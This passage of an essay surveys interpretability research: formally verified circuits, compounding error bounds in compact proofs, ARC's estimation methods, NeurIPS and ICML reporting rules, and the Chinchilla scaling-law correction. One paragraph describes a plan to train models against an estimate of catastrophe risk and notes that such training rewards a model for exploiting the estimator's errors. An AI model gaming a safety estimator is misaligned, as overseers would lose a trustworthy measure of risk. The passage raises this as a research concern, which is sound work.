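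In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising, partly because such proofs assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi also worked on the group study, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the reasoning is sound. A circuit that includes every part of a network is perfectly faithful, but it would score badly as the basis for a compact proof because it saves no work.

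### Circuits with provable guarantees

A proof can also cover the circuit itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers and prove three things about them:

- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's for every input in a region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph.
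- Patching robustness: the agreement holds whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, within the range that inputs from a region can produce.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need, in one of four senses.

Input robustness can be proved by joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. An existing verifier can then bound the difference between the two outputs over the whole input region. For patching robustness, the copy has its own input, and the parts outside the circuit take their values from the full network.

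The four kinds of minimality are easiest to see in their toy example, a network with six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Part 1 outputs $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 both output $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 both output the XOR of the inputs, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six parts, which always equals $x_2$.

| Kind | Requirement | Circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
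| Quasi-minimal | There is a part whose removal breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

Parts 2 and 3 in the locally minimal circuit cancel each other out, as in Niels and Iván's example, so the circuit still works if both are removed. The usual search, which removes parts one at a time for as long as the circuit still works, can stop at a circuit like this. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts never breaks a working circuit. That condition is met when a circuit has to pass both robustness checks, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and a further condition on the activations holds.

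For each classifier, they ran this search on 100 batches of images, once with sampled inputs and once with the verifier. The circuits consist of neurons in the handwritten-digit classifier and filters in the other three.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
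| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold across the region by design, because the search keeps a removal only if the verifier approves it. The more informative results are how often the ordinary circuits failed and how few extra parts it took to fix them. Circuits found by replacing the other parts with zeros or averages did somewhat better on the patching test, but only 33% to 63% of them held. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, so obtaining the guarantee is slow by comparison, even for these small classifiers.

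These guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images, whereas those for the largest-number task cover every input. A proved circuit is also only a list of parts, so we can know that seven filters reproduce a classifier's output near certain images without knowing what any of them detects.

### Errors that compound

Gross and colleagues' explanation of how the head attends depends on a product of several matrices that is very close to a much simpler matrix. When they simplified the product directly, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made it useless. They could explain why the errors don't combine this badly only by multiplying out the matrices, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation.

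Every additional layer makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce compact proofs automatically, since writing a new proof by hand for each network and task had been the main obstacle to using them more widely. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the reconstruction error at layer $l$, then

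$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can triple a difference and adds 0.1, the limit after four layers is $0.1 \times (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 4$. The real error might stay close to 0.1, but a proof can't use that without a reason.

In a small language model that writes children's stories, this method gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction error rose by only 20%. However, at the same setting, the crosscoder preserved only about half as much of the model's performance in the layer they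 examined.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on the error sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing the activations of language models, including GPT-2. They also test transcoders, which imitate an MLP using sparse features. Working one layer at a time, they define a region around the activations produced when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms, then use a verifier to bound the error anywhere in that region. The error grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth wasn't just a result of the verifier being too cautious.

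Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the objective cut the proved error by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym. This is plausible, since a faithful copy of a fragile model won't give stable explanations.

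Their guarantees don't yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model. The region at each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer could produce, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 it is about five times too small. AI tools helped them run the experiments and formalise their proofs in Lean, so the labour of writing proofs may soon matter less, but these tools don't solve the problem of errors that have no short explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem.

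### Estimates instead of bounds

One way around the problem is to look for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case, as Gross and colleagues suggested. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that funded their project, has since taken up a version of this idea. Its post *Competing with sampling* says the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would read it and estimate how the network behaves. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, the group conjectured that whenever random sampling can estimate something about a network, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well.

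For example, suppose a single ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and receives two independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum of its inputs is then normal with a standard deviation of 5, so its average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Estimating that average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take around 85,000 inputs.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track averages, correlations and further corrections from layer to layer. For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, they prove that reaching a sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$ takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers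 polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare events, where sampling is weakest.

Using these estimates means giving up soundness. The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't rule out a large error for a particular network, and training produces weights that are far from random. The estimates also don't explain the mechanism, so they can't replace compact proofs as a test of explanations.

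*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such training also rewards the model for exploiting errors in the estimate, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate during that training. The random networks in these experiments were not trained to fool the estimator.

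## What a paper has to report

Anyone with a network's weights can rerun a compact proof and get the same bound. But most claims about networks rest on experiments, which readers can check only if the paper describes them in enough detail. The main machine learning conferences have rules about what authors must describe, but interpretability researchers have several proposals and no agreed standard.

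### What the conferences ask for

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are two of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist that authors attach to their papers, based partly on an earlier checklist for reproducibility. The 2026 version has 16 questions. Authors answer each one yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. According to the 2026 template, NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, but it usually accepts a "no" if the authors give a good reason. ICML relies on a few general rules in its 2026 call for papers.

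| Subject | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of claims | The abstract and introduction should match the results and state important assumptions. A "no" here counts against the paper. | Authors must state all claims clearly and support them with reproducible experiments or sound theory. |
| Theorems | Authors should give every assumption and a complete proof, which can go in an appendix. | The general rule on claims applies. |
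| Error bars | Authors should give them, or similar information, at least for the experiments behind the main claims. | The call has no separate rule. |
| Code | Encouraged. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking it, unless code is central to the contribution. | Encouraged, and it counts in the decision. |
| Use of AI | Authors should describe it if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. | Authors are free to use AI tools, and ICML encourages them to explain notable uses in their research. |

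Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors who report error bars should state what varies between measurements (such as the random seed or the test data), how they calculated the bars, and whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. The two can differ a lot. If the results of five training runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error is only 0.9. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed attempts. This gives readers some idea of how many things the authors tried.

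Both conferences hold authors responsible for everything in the paper, including anything a language model wrote. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook exempts editing and basic help with code from disclosure. The conference's separate track for position papers is stricter about AI-written text, and NeurIPS announced that the track's organisers had decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total.

Reviewers have a lot of discretion in how they check what a paper reports. NeurIPS tells authors in its template that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the handbook it tells reviewers to "feel free" to use it. It expects reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. ICML aims for three reviews per paper and lets reviewers decide whether to read the appendices, which often contain the long proofs. A mistake like the one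 in Adam's convergence proof could therefore get through at either conference. Under a rule added in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission, the reviews and the discussion with the authors for each accepted paper, so readers can see what the reviewers questioned.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger language model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fit an equation for the loss at the end of training:

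$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data.

The computing budget $C$ is roughly proportional to $ND$. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, and it follows that the best model size grows as $C^a$ and the best amount of data as $C^{1-a}$, where

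$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate, which is roughly what the other two methods found. The fitted equation gave about 0.454, so 100 times the computing power would mean a model 8 times as large and 12 times as much data, instead of 10 times each.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit. They had to recover the data from a scatter plot in the original paper, where each point represented one model. A point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss.

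1. They converted the PDF to a vector format, which stores the position and colour of every point as numbers.
2. They used the labels on the axes to turn positions into model sizes and amounts of compute. The number of tokens follows from these, since training takes about six operations per parameter per token.
3. They matched each colour to the plot's colour scale. The scale has only 256 colours, so this gave the loss to within about 0.01.

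The result was 245 data points. The equation was fitted to 240 of them, leaving out five from models that had been trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses.

| Quantity | Original estimate | New estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
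| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| $a$ | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

The last row is the most striking because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the law its name, on 20 tokens per parameter. Only the corrected equation matches that ratio, although the published one was supposed to justify the model.

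The original paper also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the published one would need about $50^2 = 2{,}500$ times as many training runs. That is 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. (The correction has a slip of its own here. It prints the product as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000, but the conclusion is the same.)

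A reader could have found a problem by subtraction alone. The share of growth that goes to data is $1-a$, so its interval should have been 0.545 to 0.546, but the original paper gave 0.542 to 0.543.

After the first version of the correction appeared, Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, explained what had happened. The team had fitted the equation with a program that adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvements become negligible. They had given it the average error over all the runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early.

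The early stopping also explains the narrow interval. The team had used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, refits the equation to each, and measures how much the answers vary. The program stopped early on every refit, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the answers were nearly identical.

Rounding caused most of the poor fit to the recovered data. The paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term from 0.30 to 0.34. On Besiroglu and colleagues' measure, where higher is better, the rounded equation scored 562, the unrounded one 838 and the new one 880. The early stopping still accounts for much of the difference in the recommended number of tokens.

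The new estimates come from a little over half of the original runs, and some constants depend heavily on the choice to leave out five runs. With those five included, $B$ is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data barely constrain it. Besiroglu and colleagues report both versions, and in both, the best number of tokens per parameter is close to 20. But for much larger budgets, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

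*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the 2022 Chinchilla results respond to various changes and found their main guidance robust. It also describes work on why Chinchilla disagreed with a scaling law from 2020. The disagreement arose partly because the earlier law used a count that left out some parameters, so a paper needs to define what it means by "number of parameters".

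### Do checklists prevent mistakes?

The Chinchilla paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, a year after the conference introduced its checklist. The authors could truthfully have answered "yes" to the question about error bars, since they gave intervals and used a standard method. But they ran the software incorrectly, and the surest way to expose the mistake was to publish the code and data, the checklist items on which NeurIPS most readily accepts a "no".

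Some evidence suggests that checklists at least make authors revise their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared 234 papers with their authors' answers to the 15 questions then on the checklist. The authors had volunteered, and reviewers never saw the feedback. Over 70% of those who answered a follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would change their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate or too strict.

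These figures probably overstate the tool's usefulness. The survey before the trial had 539 responses and the one afterwards had 78, and people who found the tool useless had less reason to reply. Forty authors submitted their papers to the assistant twice, which lets us see what they changed, but without a comparison group we can't tell what they would have changed anyway. The trial also found that authors could get better marks by inventing justifications. It measured whether authors liked the feedback and acted on it, not whether published papers had fewer mistakes.

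### Proposals for interpretability

NeurIPS requires the same checklist for interpretability papers as for any other submission, but none of the questions is about circuits, probes or ablations. The closest is a note under "limitations", which says that empirical results often depend on implicit assumptions and that authors should state them.

Lin and Liu want to make this a firm requirement for papers that use causal language. Such a paper would have to:

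- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
- name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

One assumption of activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a route the network wouldn't normally use. Researchers have shown that this can happen, so it is reasonable to ask about it. Lin and Liu complain that *Interpretability in the Wild* didn't address a paper that raised the problem, but that paper came out a year later.

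Their main evidence is an audit of 30 papers that found no section on these assumptions in any of them. This is weak evidence because the coders read only titles and abstracts, where no such section could appear. A smaller audit of ten papers looked at the main text and also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part.

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues fits on half a page. A researcher writes down:

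1. the quantity measured;
2. the level of evidence the method provides (association, intervention or counterfactual);
3. the level the claim needs;
4. whether the evidence reaches that level, and if not, a weaker claim or a stronger method;
5. the alternatives that remain possible;
6. what they varied to test robustness;
7. what the claim applies to, and what it doesn't.

The fourth item is the best part, because it covers what to do when the answer is "no". The levels are less reliable. The checklist gives interchange interventions (swapping part of an activation between two inputs) as an example of counterfactual evidence, but the same paper's instructions to annotators classify a common form of them as intervention-level evidence. The checklist also has no item for a null baseline or error bars, so someone could complete every item for a probe that works just as well on a random network.

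Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think that a list alone won't be enough. They point out that useful criticism of interpretability papers is scattered across forum comments, chat servers and social media, where newcomers can't find it and where it may disappear. They propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial results at any time after publication. People would also propose guidelines there and argue about them, citing experiments. For a start, they suggest some that are already well known:

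| Problem | Guideline |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails on other data | Test it on counterfactual inputs and on data set aside for the purpose |
| The authors chose favourable examples | Use random examples or the full dataset, and report the failures |
| There are no sanity checks | Run the method on a null baseline and confirm that it does worse |
| The evidence is only correlational | Add ablations, activation patching or similar tests |

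The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and alert people who follow the claim if one of them turned out to be wrong. For example, after Heap and colleagues found that random transformers score well on automated descriptions of features, every claim that relied on those scores would get a warning. I think this is the most valuable part of the proposal, because readers of an older paper currently have no easy way to learn that its evidence has weakened. Lan and colleagues also suggest computing a probability that each claim is valid, with people making the final judgement. This suggestion is more doubtful, because such a number could easily be as uninformative as the Chinchilla interval while looking just as precise.

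Lan and colleagues' main example is the dispute over how networks multiply group elements. A guideline on baselines might have exposed the weakness of one side's tests sooner, but no guideline would have revealed the structure that both sides missed. The platform has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and it would depend on people doing work that currently brings them little credit.

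*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey and others, recommends that researchers validate their hypotheses before treating them as conclusions. Quirke cites it for the warning that people often confuse the two. Lan and colleagues cite it for the related danger that a study without thorough validation leaves too much room for subjective interpretation.

### A short report on one attention head

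The information to report is similar across all these proposals, and for a single claim it fits in a small table. Quirke's study of time arithmetic is a good example because it includes a control that many papers leave out. The claim is that moving one head's output from an addition question to a subtraction question does not transfer the addition operation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released |
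| Head | Head 0 in layer 0, the leading one of five heads that a search picked because ablating them damages time arithmetic more than other tasks |
| Inputs | Pairs of questions about clock times with matching wording, one with "after" and one with "before" |
| Definition | The head "transfers addition" if the patch favours the addition answer more than the controls do, and changes which answer the model ranks first |
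| Intervention | Replace the head's output in the subtraction question with its output from the addition question |
| Result | The log-probability of the addition answer rises by 1.209 |
| Baseline | The same patch between two questions with the same operation gives a rise of 1.338 |
| Uncertainty | No interval for the difference of −0.129 |
| Rival explanations | Several heads may carry the operation together, or the word "before" in the question may override what the patch adds |
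| Limits | One head, one model and one kind of question |

The entry for uncertainty is the weakest because it has no interval, although Quirke gives 95% intervals for some later experiments. Suppose there were 25 pairs of questions and the difference between patch and control had a standard deviation of 0.5. A 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −0.34 to 0.08, which rules out all but a very small advantage for the addition patch. If the standard deviation were 2, the interval would run from −0.95 to 0.70, and the head could transfer a fair amount of addition without the effect showing up in the results.

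The definition is also worth writing out. Without the requirement about ranking, a patch that made every answer slightly more likely might pass.

The completed table also shows how to word the claim in an abstract: "In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patching head 0 in layer 0 from addition to subtraction questions favoured the addition answer no more than a control patch did." The experiment supports this claim, but not the broader claim that "the head does not represent addition".

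### Box-ticking and small teams

Any required form may become a formality. ICML requires every paper to include a statement on its wider impact, but authors who see nothing unusual to discuss can copy two sentences that the conference provides. Readers learn almost nothing from these stock sentences. Lin and Liu expect the same danger for their section on assumptions, and want reviewers to have guidance on telling real assumptions from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

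Wording the questions carefully can reduce this problem. "What was the effect in the control?" is a better question than "Did you use a control?" because it can't be answered with a simple "yes", and someone without a control would have to invent a number. But reporting a number helps only if somebody checks it. The two inconsistent Chinchilla intervals were in print for two years before the correction, which doesn't mention the inconsistency.

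The other worry is that some checks take too many resources. A large laboratory can train a network from ten random seeds, but a student often can't, and a rule requiring it would exclude a lot of good work. Most items in the table above take only the time needed to write them down, though, and some of the statistics need little computation. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted their equation 4,000 times to estimate its uncertainty without training any models. When a check would take too many resources, NeurIPS accepts that as a reason for answering "no", and the researchers can limit their claim to the one network they trained. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploratory work or make it harder to publish.

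Incomplete reporting also makes more work for anyone who tries to check the result. Four people at Epoch AI had to infer losses from the colours of dots in a PDF because DeepMind had not published its numbers, which would have fitted in a spreadsheet of about 400 rows.
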